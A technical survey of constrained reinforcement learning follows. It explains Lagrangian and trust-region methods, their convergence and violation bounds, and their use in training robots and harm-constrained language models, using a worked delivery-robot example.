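The method can work only if some price makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that such a price exists. For any λ, the largest value of L is at least the best reward achievable within the budget, because a policy within the budget pays no net penalty. Strong duality means that the right λ closes the gap:

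min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ) = the largest V(π) with J(π) ≤ d.

If the robot's reward is measured relative to the detour, the largest value of L is 0.29 at λ = 3, 0.15 at λ = 5 and 0.21 at λ = 7. The best reward within the budget is also 0.15 (0.3 × 0.5).

Strong duality holds even though reward and cost can depend on a policy's parameters in complicated ways. The proof uses the discounted share of time the agent spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. The best achievable reward therefore shows diminishing returns as the budget loosens, which is the property strong duality requires.

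A neural network that can match every policy to within ε falls short of this result by an amount at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use cannot match every policy this closely, because they output only the mean of the action and sometimes its variance.

The theorem also assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget by a positive margin. Nobody has to know this policy, but its margin limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the bound λ ≤ H/Ξ, where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ξ is the margin, and rewards are at most 1 per step. The detour gives the robot a margin of 0.03, so with 500 steps the optimal multiplier is at most about 16,700. If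 every possible route had a fall rate of at least 0.029, the margin would be at most 0.001 and the bound at least 500,000, so the multiplier might have to rise much further before the robot met the budget.

Strong duality relates the values of two optimisation problems and doesn't constrain the policies that the robot runs while solving them. Paternain and colleagues also bound the number of updates to λ needed to bring the dual value, the largest value of L for the current λ, close to the optimum, assuming that the agent trains to near-optimality after each update. Under that assumption, the delivery robot would fall on 10% of trips whenever λ was below 5 and never fall when it was above 5. In their experiment, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. It learned to use the safe bridge, but the training curves show the duality gap, not the number of unsafe crossings.

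### Why the last policy can circle

At the correct multiplier, λ = 5, both routes are worth the same to the robot, so every value of x from 0 to 100% maximises the Lagrangian. The 30% policy is optimal, but nothing makes the robot stop there, because all the other policies are optimal too. When λ is below 5, the robot moves towards the short route, and when λ is above 5, it moves towards the detour.

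*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the same effect by comparing the two updates to a weight on a spring. The multiplier acts as the pull towards the budget, and the curvature of the reward and cost functions acts as friction. In the two-route problem, both functions are straight lines in x, so there is no friction and the swings never die down. If the robot computed both updates from the old values, instead of using the new λ for x, the swings would grow by a factor of about 1.4 per update until x reached 0 or 100%.

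Choosing the multiplier optimally at every update would not help either, because the multiplier that minimizes L is the highest one allowed when the policy is over budget and zero when it is under budget. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and add a term to the objective to avoid it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an even simpler environment. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. It has to pass through the middle region to get from one to the other, and it cannot stay there two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no set of fixed weights singles out this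 policy. If time in the first region is worth the most, the agent stays there forever. If time in all three regions is worth the same, every policy is equally good, including one that never visits the second region.

### What Reward Constrained Policy Optimization proves

Tessler and colleagues prove a stronger kind of convergence for their algorithm, RCPO. With probability 1, the policy and the multiplier themselves converge to a fixed point where the policy is within the budget. The theorem needs two main assumptions besides bounded values and noise.

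One condition concerns the step sizes at update k, α_k for the policy and η_k for the multiplier. Each must sum to infinity over all updates, so that the parameters can move any distance, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The ratio η_k/α_k must also shrink to zero, which makes the multiplier ever slower relative to the policy. For example, α_k = 1/k^0.6 and η_k = 1/k meet these requirements.

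The other assumption is that every local minimum of the expected cost lies within the budget, so an agent that only reduced its cost by small changes would always end up safe. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a limit on torque, which can always comply by not moving. The delivery robot might break the assumption if it has learned to drive along a narrow strip beside the stairwell, where it falls on 20% of trips and any small change in steering causes more falls. No multiplier, however large, would then push it towards a different corridor.

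RCPO also trains the policy on a discounted penalty, which gives little weight to falls late in an episode, but it updates the multiplier using the real constraint. The proof therefore assumes that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the real constraint.

The robot can circle endlessly despite this theorem because, as Paternain and colleagues observe, such proofs treat the multiplier as constant while the policy settles. That is reasonable if the settled policy changes gradually with the multiplier. But in the two-route problem, the settled policy jumps from always taking the short route to always taking the detour as λ passes 5, so the multiplier can settle at 5 while the robot keeps switching routes.

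In the torque experiments, RCPO came close to the 25% limit much more reliably than any fixed weight. Its six final policies used between 15.2% and 26.7% torque, and three were slightly over the limit.

### Three gaps in the guarantee

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems describe only the limit of training. Suppose the multiplier λ starts at zero and, until it reaches 5, the robot always takes the short route, exceeding its budget by 0.07 at every update. With step sizes η_k = 100/k, the multiplier passes 5 at the first update. With η_k = 1/k, it takes about 10³¹ updates. Both choices satisfy RCPO's step-size conditions, so the same limit theorem applies to both. Stooke and colleagues also point out that proofs that require the multiplier to change slowly allow for many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

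Müller and colleagues explain that the basic scheme guarantees convergence only for the mixture policy, which draws one of the past iterates at random for each episode. Over the six blocks in the table, the robot's average fall rate is exactly 0.03 and its average short-route share is 30%, so the mixture is optimal. But half of the iterates are over budget. Someone who stops training and keeps the latest policy may get a fall rate anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. To deploy the mixture, they would have to store every iterate, and the robot would run an unsafe policy in half of its episodes.

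The same averaging affects how theorists count harm during training. The weak violation sums expected cost minus budget over all episodes, so safe episodes offset unsafe ones and the robot's total is zero. The strong violation sums only the excesses, which for the robot come to two falls every 300 episodes. Müller and colleagues compare the weak violation to making up for crashing a vehicle into a wall by driving too cautiously in the next episode. They modify the basic scheme to bound the strong violation.

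Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the circling. Their policy takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, and the agent keeps updating λ from its own experience after training. They prove that if a strictly safe policy exists, the agent's actual average cost over an unlimited run meets the constraint with probability 1. The robot would therefore alternate between cautious and reckless weeks for as long as it worked in the building.

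Finally, the constraint limits the expected cost per episode, not the cost of bad episodes. Many benchmark tasks have episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. A policy can meet this limit with a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, or with a cost of zero in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5%. Over 1,000 episodes, the second policy produces 25 in which the robot does harm at every step. The limit does prevent a larger share of such episodes, because a mean cost of 25 allows at most 2.5% of episodes to have a cost of 1,000 or more.

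Real cost distributions are less extreme but still very uneven. *Saute RL* (2022) reports training costs for a simulated car that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. With a plain Lagrangian method, the mean cost was 16.7, but 10% of episodes had a cost of at least 51 and 1% had a cost of at least 64. With no constraint, the mean was 19.9 and the 99th percentile was 68, so the Lagrangian method lowered the mean by about a sixth but hardly changed the worst episodes. A variant that constrained the average of the worst outcomes reduced the mean to 1.0 and the 99th percentile to 39.

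### What happens during training

Stooke and colleagues tested the plain Lagrangian method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move around an arena full of hazards. In most of the tasks they tried, they saw oscillation or overshoot that was slow to settle. In one run with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Raising the multiplier's step size made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also reduced the reward, because the multiplier jumped between its extremes in response to noise.

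They therefore replaced the multiplier update with a PID controller, a standard tool for keeping a machine at a set speed or temperature. The plain update corresponds to the integral part of such a controller, which reacts to the accumulated excess. PID adds a proportional part, which reacts to the current excess, and a derivative part, which reacts to increases in cost:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest increase).

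The coefficients K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each part. If the delivery robot adds 50 times its current excess to the multiplier from the earlier example, its fall rate goes 0.040, 0.045, 0.033, 0.024, 0.026, 0.031 and then settles at 0.03 instead of circling. The first three blocks are still over budget, because the controller can react only to falls that have already happened.

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional part removed most of the oscillation that rose above the noise and kept rewards high over a wide range of step sizes. They scored each run by the strong violation, which adds up only the amounts over budget across all iterates. The proportional part improved this score in all four tasks, except at the highest step sizes, where the integral part was already fast. The derivative part reduced overshoot further. These results are experimental, and Stooke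 and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots cost throughout training for three multiplier updates, with a cost limit of 25. The paper's method, ADRC, estimates how the changing policy is pushing costs up or down and corrects for it. It also lowers its target gradually from the robot's current cost to the limit, so it allows some early violations by design. The table gives the mean cost of all training episodes in four wheeled-robot tasks, with the share of episodes over the limit in brackets.

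| Task | Plain Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 84 (90%) | 69 (85%) | 34 (50%) |
| CarCircle | 34 (47%) | 31 (53%) | 19 (21%) |
| RacecarGoal | 54 (81%) | 49 (72%) | 30 (47%) |
| RacecarPush | 36 (58%) | 50 (71%) | 29 (47%) |

Mean cost is the fairer measure of compliance, since a policy can meet the limit on average while single episodes exceed it. The plain method and PID had mean costs above the limit in all four tasks, and ADRC did in three. PID was clearly worse than the plain method on RacecarPush. Results varied widely between the five runs of each method, with a standard deviation of 40 for the plain method on CarButton.

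The task matters at least as much as the update rule. With a four-legged robot, the plain method's mean cost stayed below 18 in all four tasks, and in three of them fewer than 1% of episodes exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on ADRC's average excess, but it holds in the long run and for a simplified model of training.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, plotted training costs for ten algorithms at the same limit of 25. They found that most had trouble staying consistently safe because their costs oscillated near the limit. Tuning is part of the problem. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID and the plain method even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID on a task with several simultaneous constraints and found that it followed the limits steadily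 only for a narrow range of coefficients.

### Language models under a harm budget

Lagrangian methods are also used to train language models, where the agent's actions are the words it writes. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), one learned model scores each response for helpfulness (the reward), another scores it for harm (the cost), and a multiplier balances the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

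A recent example, *Safety as a Budget* (2026), trains models that read both images and text. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. On prompts held back from training, 8.9% of responses were harmful with ordinary GRPO and 4.8% with the constraint. The share was lower with the constraint in every repetition of the experiment.

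Simply adding a multiplier to GRPO failed for two reasons. The first was that the harm scorer was biased, and the multiplier responds to the measured harm rate. If the budget is 5% and the scorer wrongly flags 6% of harmless responses, the multiplier will keep rising even if the model writes nothing harmful. *Safety as a Budget* corrects the scores using a few hundred labelled responses.

The second reason was that GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which can cancel the multiplier. If two responses are equally helpful but one is harmful, their penalised scores differ by λ. Dividing by the group's spread turns them into +1 and −1, whatever λ is. The remedy is to rescale helpfulness and harm separately and then apply the multiplier, as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also recommends.

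Violations during training matter much less for a language model than for the delivery robot. If the model writes instructions for a poison during training, only the scoring program receives them. Its developers care about how the finished model behaves, so a guarantee about the end of training is close to the one they need. The same applies to robots that practise in simulation, such as those that *SafeDojo* (2026) trains with a Lagrangian form of GRPO inside a learned model of the world.

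The other two gaps remain. Developers usually release a single set of weights instead of a mixture, and an average harm rate of 4.8% could come from a few kinds of request that succeed nearly every time. The first gap also returns when training has effects outside the computer. A language model that learns by sending real emails or running commands on a live server can do damage from its first update, and a multiplier that starts near zero will do little to stop it.

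## Bounds on the violations added up over training

The theorems for Lagrangian methods describe where training ends up, and leave open how much harm the agent does on the way. To measure that, theorists use the weak and the strong violation. Write πₖ for the policy in episode k, K for the number of episodes, and [x]₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Both sums run over all K episodes:

- weak violation: Weak(K) = Σ (J(πₖ) − d)
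- strong violation: Strong(K) = Σ [J(πₖ) − d]₊

Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones only in the weak sum, which researchers call error cancellation.

### When cancellation matters

Suppose the delivery robot's fall rate alternates between 0.06 and 0 per episode, against a budget of 0.03. Over 1,000 episodes, it is over budget by 0.03 in 500 and under by 0.03 in the other 500, so its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 15. On average, it falls 500 × 0.06 = 30 times. A robot with a steady fall rate of 0.03 also falls 30 times on average, but its strong violation is 0.

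By definition, the expected total cost of training is Kd + Weak(K), so a bound on the weak sum limits total expected harm. If all falls are equally bad and their damage adds up, a weak bound is enough, and lowering the strong violation from 15 to 0 may not prevent any falls. But a weak bound does not limit the cost of any one episode. A robot that is certain to fall in each of its first 30 episodes and never falls again also has a weak violation of 0.

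The strong sum matters when a safe episode cannot make up for a dangerous one. People who visit the building on the robot's bad days face twice the permitted risk, and the good days do not reduce it. The strong sum also matters when harm begins only above the budget. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the examples of power grids, where overloads cause thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia. If the cost is the heat a motor absorbs on a trip and the budget is the heat it can safely shed, a cool trip does not repair a winding that burnt on an earlier one. Since the strong sum uses expected costs, an unlucky trip can still burn out the motor.

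### The question from 2020

In 2020, Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta analysed four algorithms for CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Two of the algorithms plan by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of time spent on each state and action. Their strong violation grows only in proportion to √K, but the planning is slow. The other two use Lagrange multipliers, and Efroni and co-authors could bound only their weak violation. They left open whether a Lagrangian method's strong violation could grow more slowly than K, which would make the average excess per episode shrink to zero.

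Müller and colleagues point out that the difficulty came from the method itself, because its policies do circle. The circling robot from the previous section accumulates about 7 units of strong violation in 1,000 episodes and 6,700 in a million.

### How regularisation stops the circling

Müller and colleagues were the first to answer the question, and the answer was yes. They add a term with a small weight τ to the Lagrangian:

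L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ(entropy of π + ½λ²).

The entropy is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly over the available actions. The policy still maximises this expression and the multiplier still minimises it, so the policy earns a bonus for staying random and the multiplier pays for being large. The multiplier update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J(π) − d)),

with a cap on how high λ can go. At each update λ now loses a fraction ητ of its value, so old violations fade from the running total.

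In the example of the robot choosing between the detour and the short route, with η = 100 as before and τ = 0.001, the multiplier loses 10% of its value per update. The swings in the fall rate then shrink by about 5% per update, and after 50 updates less than a tenth of the original swing remains. In this small problem, nearly all of the damping comes from the shrinking multiplier. The entropy bonus removes another cause of circling by making exactly one mixture of the two routes best for each λ, whereas every mixture would otherwise be equally good at λ = 5.

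But regularisation also moves the point where training settles. The multiplier stops changing when J(π) − d = τλ, because its shrinkage then balances the excess. With λ close to 5, the robot settles at a fall rate of 0.035 instead of 0.03, so it accumulates 5 units of strong violation per 1,000 episodes, hardly fewer than when it was oscillating. A τ ten times smaller cuts the excess to 0.0005, but the oscillations then shrink by only 0.5% per update.

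Müller and colleagues therefore make τ shrink with the number of episodes K, as K^(−1/7), and let the cap on λ grow as K^(1/14). Their bound on the excess in one episode includes the product of τ and this cap, which is proportional to K^(−1/14). Summed over K episodes, this term grows as K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strong violation is at most C × K^0.93. The same holds for the strong regret, which is the total reward lost across episodes compared with the best policy within the budget, counting only episodes where reward is lost.

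The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and a strictly safe policy. The formulas for the step size and the cap include that policy's margin, so the designer needs some idea of how large it is. The factor C grows as the problem gets larger and the margin gets smaller. Even with C = 1, the bound is 617 for 1,000 episodes and 380,000 for a million. A robot that fell in every episode would have a total excess of 970 and 970,000, respectively. The bound on the average excess drops below 0.03, the size of the budget, only after more than 10²¹ episodes. The result is important because it was the first to prove that the average excess must eventually vanish for an algorithm of this kind.

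The method did much better in simulation. Müller and colleagues generated random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward conflicted with safety. The plain Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint, while the regularised version settled down. Changing the plain method's learning rate made it swing faster or slower but did not shrink the swings. The plain method did better by the weak measure. The researchers set the step size and τ by hand because the benefit takes very many episodes to appear with the theorem's values.

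### From K^0.93 to the square root

Stradi and colleagues brought the rate for Lagrangian methods down to √K. Their multiplier is zero when the current policy seems to be within the budget and (H + 1)/ρ when it seems to be over, where H is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget. The algorithm needs ρ as an input.

The high value is large enough that no policy can score better than the best safe policy. Suppose it is 10 for the delivery robot. Taking the short route on 30% of trips exactly meets the budget and scores 0.15. At 60%, the robot earns 0.3 but gets a penalty of 10 × 0.03 = 0.3, so it scores 0. At 0%, it earns nothing and gets no penalty, so it also scores 0. The robot that alternates between 60% and 0% therefore loses 0.15 relative to the best safe policy in every episode, and no episode has a gain to cancel these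 losses. An algorithm that keeps the total loss small must therefore keep the violations small too.

A multiplier that jumps between extremes does less damage here than the similar "bang-bang" response that causes trouble in practice, because it reacts to the current excess rather than a running total and because the policy changes slowly. With a policy step size of 0.01, the short-route share changes by half a percentage point per update, so once the robot reaches its budget, its fall rate stays within 0.0005 of that budget. This calculation assumes the robot knows its fall rate. The full algorithm has to estimate it, and relies on a policy learner whose guarantee holds even when the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

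The bound on strong violation, without logarithmic factors, is

H³mX√(AK) + H⁵m,

where m is the number of constraints, A is the number of actions and X is the number of states, counted separately for each step. The factor √K is 32 for 1,000 episodes and 1,000 for a million. The other factors matter more. For a problem of the size that Müller and colleagues tested, with hidden constants set to 1, the formula gives about 224,000 for 1,000 episodes and 7 million for a million. With five steps that cost at most 1 each, the violation can never exceed 5,000 and 5 million, so the bound is vacuous in both cases.

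Where data are scarce, these algorithms also assume the lowest cost that the data allow, so a robot that has never opened a door treats it as safe and may open it. The strong violation still grows slowly because the agent soon learns from the result.

The newest result extends the √K rate to problems with very many states. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, assume that costs, rewards and transition probabilities are all linear in a known list of features, such as distance to the stairwell, so the bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Costs and rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, provided the agent learns the whole cost function after each one. The algorithm requires that some policy meets the budget in every episode, but that policy doesn't have to be strictly below the budget. This helps when the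 safest available route is barely within the budget, because a bound that divides by the margin is then too large to be useful.

### Shrinking safety margins

An agent that aims below its budget has some room for error. Zuo and colleagues use this idea in FlexDOME, a regularised Lagrangian method that replaces the budget d in episode t with d − εₜ. The safety margin εₜ shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. Their bound on the excess in one episode has the form

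[learning error + regularisation bias − εₜ]₊.

Earlier methods also used safety margins, but only to offset the violations in total, which is enough for the weak sum. FlexDOME's margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover. Once it covers them, the excess is zero in every later episode, and the strong violation stops growing except for logarithmic factors. However, the agent loses reward, and the strong regret grows as K^(5/6). With constants set to 1, that is 316 for 1,000 episodes and 100,000 for a million.

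The margin is too large early in training. The delivery robot's budget is 0.03, so a margin above 0.03 would require a negative fall rate. The proof takes effect only once the margin is below half of the available room, which for the robot means below 0.015. A margin of exactly t^(−1/6) takes about 88 billion episodes to shrink to 0.015, and the theorem's margin is larger. Until then, the bound counts every episode as the worst possible, so for the robot it is vacuous at both 1,000 and a million episodes.

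In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. On random problems with 20 states, FlexDOME's violations stayed close to zero, while the plain method and an earlier regularised one oscillated. FlexDOME also oscillated when the researchers removed its regularisation, so the margin alone was not enough. These results support the idea, but only for margins far smaller than the ones in the proof.

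Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, list another algorithm with a constant bound. This algorithm needs neither a safe policy nor its margin in advance. Its bound is proportional to 1/ρ⁴. For the robot, ρ = 0.03 and 1/ρ⁴ is 1.2 million, more than the violation from falling in each of a million episodes. The same comparison lists algorithms that start from a known safe policy as having no violation.

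The table shows only how each bound on strong violation grows with K, with every other factor set to 1.

| Algorithm | Growth | 1,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | 617 | 380,000 | Finite states, margin known |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | 32 | 1,000 | Finite states, margin known |
| Yu and colleagues | √K | 32 | 1,000 | Linear structure, costs revealed after each episode |
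| Zuo and colleagues | Constant | 1 | 1 | Finite states, margin known |

### Guarantees for the last policy

A small strong violation still permits an occasional bad episode, possibly the last one. Last-iterate convergence rules this out in the long run, because the policy the agent holds at the end of training is itself close to optimal and close to satisfying the budget. Müller et al. and Zuo et al. both prove last-iterate convergence for finite problems.

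*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to linear CMDPs and some more general classes. It also reduces the number of episodes needed to bring the last policy within ε of the best reward and of the budget, from proportional to ε^(−14) in the analysis of Müller and colleagues to proportional to ε^(−6). With constants set to 1, the guaranteed error after 1,000 episodes is 0.32 instead of 0.61, and after a million it is 0.1 instead of 0.37. Guaranteeing an error as small as the robot's budget of 0.03 takes 1.4 billion episodes instead of 2 × 10²¹.

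Tran and colleagues get this improvement by setting the cap on λ just high enough that the multiplier always settles below it. The excess at the point where it settles is then exactly τλ, as in the two-route problem, so τ only has to shrink in proportion to ε. Müller and colleagues had to raise the cap for greater accuracy, so their τ had to shrink in proportion to ε².

The number of episodes the theorem requires grows with the sixteenth power of the episode length, a factor of about 150 billion for five-step episodes. The theorem assumes a strictly safe policy with a known margin. It applies only to the policy at the end of a run whose length is set in advance, so it does not bound violations earlier in training. In a synthetic linear problem with 15,000 policy updates, regularisation made the late policies much steadier.

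### How many episodes a safe result takes

Liu and colleagues count the episodes an algorithm needs to return a good policy. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to ε and earn up to ε less than the best safe policy. This takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states. Learning without a constraint takes as many in the worst case, so a constraint that allows small violations adds almost no episodes. Under strict feasibility, the policy must not exceed the budget at all, and the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget.

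In a problem with five states, five actions and five steps, relaxed feasibility at ε = 0.1 takes about 310,000 episodes. Strict feasibility at the same ε takes 7.8 million episodes if the margin is 1 and 780 million if it is 0.1. The relaxed guarantee is ε = 1.8 after 1,000 episodes and ε = 0.056 after a million, where the largest possible total cost is 5. These figures are again calculated with hidden constants set to 1.

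The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies the agent ran, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. If the mixture is within the budget, the weak violation over training is at most zero. For a robot that trained for the required number of episodes, the theorem would therefore also guarantee that expected falls during training average at most 0.03 per episode. The algorithm achieves this by aiming slightly below the budget, so that episodes under the budget offset those over it.

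### Counting every unsafe step

Xiong and colleagues use a stricter measure, the step-wise violation. Each state s has a cost c(s), which should not exceed a limit ℓ. The measure adds up [c(s) − ℓ]₊ over every state that the agent actually visits in training, so low costs at some steps or in some episodes cannot offset violations in others.

Their algorithm begins by treating every state as safe. It records where each action has led and marks a state as unsafe when its measured cost is over the limit by more than noise could explain. It then works backwards from these states, also marking a state as unsafe if every action in it has led to an unsafe state at least once.

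The main source of harm is surprises, when an action leads somewhere new. This can happen at most S²AH times in all, and each time the agent may spend up to H steps in unsafe states, which gives a bound of about S²AH² + √(SHK). With five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the bound is about 3,300 out of 5,000 steps for 1,000 episodes. For a million episodes it is about 8,100 out of 5 million steps, or less than 0.01 per episode. At that length the guarantee is meaningful, at least if the hidden constants are small.

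The method requires a policy that never reaches an unsafe state, whatever happens by chance. If the floor is so slippery that every route carries some risk of a fall, no such policy exists and the theorem does not apply, even though a budget of 0.03 would still make sense.

### The distance to neural networks

Müller and colleagues wanted a theorem for Lagrangian methods because, they note, most modern methods that use neural networks for constrained problems are Lagrangian. But their proof depends on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state at each step, and those counts determine how far to trust each estimate. A robot that sees through a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would be zero or one and the estimates would be worthless.

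Using features avoids the counting, but only if the features describe the environment well enough. The theorem of Yu and colleagues requires them to describe it exactly. Tran and colleagues allow richer functions for estimating rewards and costs. They also allow some error in fitting the policy, but this error limits how close the last policy can get to the budget. Their policy is still a simple formula over fixed features, with a finite set of actions. They leave to future work continuous actions, such as steering angles, and neural networks for both the policy and its value estimates.

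Adding a shrinking multiplier, an entropy bonus or a safety margin to a neural-network method is easy and might well reduce its oscillations. But none of the theorems above would apply to the modified method, so the evidence for its safety during training would have to come from counting accidents.

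## Trust-region updates: a limit on how much worse one update can be

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has a safety theorem that applies to neural networks and doesn't require state counts or known features. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose method of its kind with "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The theorem bounds the new policy's expected cost after every update, so it covers the policies the agent runs while learning. At the settings people use, however, the bound is usually too large to be informative.

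### Predicting the cost of a new policy

An agent about to change its policy has data only from the old one. If the two policies behave alike, the old data should predict the new policy's cost well. CPO therefore restricts each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. The average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits may not exceed δ. (In this section, δ is the size of the trust region and not a failure probability.)

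The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. If the delivery robot falls on 1% of its visits to a corridor under the old policy, and walking straight on there always causes a fall, then walking straight on has a cost advantage of 0.99.

At each update, CPO searches the trust region for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. It recomputes the weight on cost each time, so the weight doesn't lag behind the violations as a Lagrange multiplier can when it accumulates over many updates.

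### Five steps to the bound

Write π for the old policy, π′ for the new one and J for expected discounted cost.

1. The performance-difference identity, which goes back to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002, is exact: J(π′) − J(π) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states that the new policy visits. Each state counts by its discounted share of the agent's time.

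2. The agent has no data on those states yet, so CPO averages over the states that the old policy visits. Let ε be the largest expected cost advantage, ignoring its sign, that the new policy has in any state. Let G be the difference between the two policies' shares of time, added up over all states. The prediction is then wrong by at most εG/(1 − γ).

3. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues prove that G is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one different action can send the agent down a different path for the rest of the episode.

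4. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The trust region therefore keeps the average distance to at most √(δ/2).

5. Multiplying these factors together gives a largest possible error of √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)². Since the predicted cost is within the budget d,

J(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The prediction fails when two changes reinforce each other. Suppose the old robot enters the corridor on 1% of its trips and, once inside, walks on into the stairwell 1% of the time, which gives a fall rate of 0.0001. The new policy enters on 20% of trips and walks on half of the time, so its fall rate is 0.1. The predicted fall rate is only 0.007, well within the budget of 0.03, because entering more often adds little when the robot nearly always turns back, as the old one did, and walking on more often adds little when the robot is rarely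 in the corridor. If each decision takes a single step and γ = 0.99, the average KL divergence is about 0.0045, so CPO with δ = 0.01 would allow this update.

### The bound in numbers

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 1,400 times ε. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound on failure probability is informative only if ε is below about 0.0007. If the new policy is one percentage point more likely to step into the stairwell from the square beside it, ε is about 0.01 and the bound is about 14. In the corridor example, ε is 0.49 and the bound is 686, while the true fall rate is 0.1.

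Achiam and colleagues' experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the multiple to about 5,600. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot had a cost limit of 10. If costs are at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules nothing out in that task unless ε is below 0.034.

Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound only slowly, because the added term shrinks with the square root of δ. Each step gets shorter at the same rate, so learning slows in proportion. The table holds ε at 0.01.

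| δ | Added term | Step length relative to δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1.4 | 1/10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.14 | 1/100 |
| 0.00000005 | 0.03 | 1/450 |

In the last row, the added term is as large as the robot's whole budget, and a policy change that took 500 updates would take more than 220,000. The real trade-off is probably less severe, since a policy that changes less should also have a smaller ε. If ε shrinks in proportion to the step length, steps 22 times shorter are enough, and the same change takes about 11,000 updates. But nobody can set ε or check it in advance, because it depends on the worst state anywhere in the building, including states the robot has never visited.

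### What the theorem assumes and what the software does

The theorem assumes that the current policy is within the budget, or close enough to it that some policy in the trust region has a predicted cost within the budget. It also assumes that the agent knows its current expected cost and its cost advantages exactly, and that it solves the update problem exactly.

The first assumption can fail even when the other two hold. An update may take the policy over budget by as much as the error term, and the trust region around the new policy may contain no policy that meets the budget, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which adds the error term to the predicted cost before comparing it with the budget. If the first policy is within the budget, this update keeps every later policy within it too. They set it aside because its steps would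 be too small when γ is close to 1. For a robot that currently never falls, with ε at 0.01, the stricter update allows a KL divergence of about 0.00000005 (last row of the table).

The software departs from the other two assumptions. It replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, which makes the problem easy to solve with thousands of parameters. It estimates all the quantities from sampled episodes. It then shortens the proposed step until the predicted cost and the KL divergence meet their limits, but this check uses the same samples. If no step within the trust region can meet the budget, the software takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce cost.

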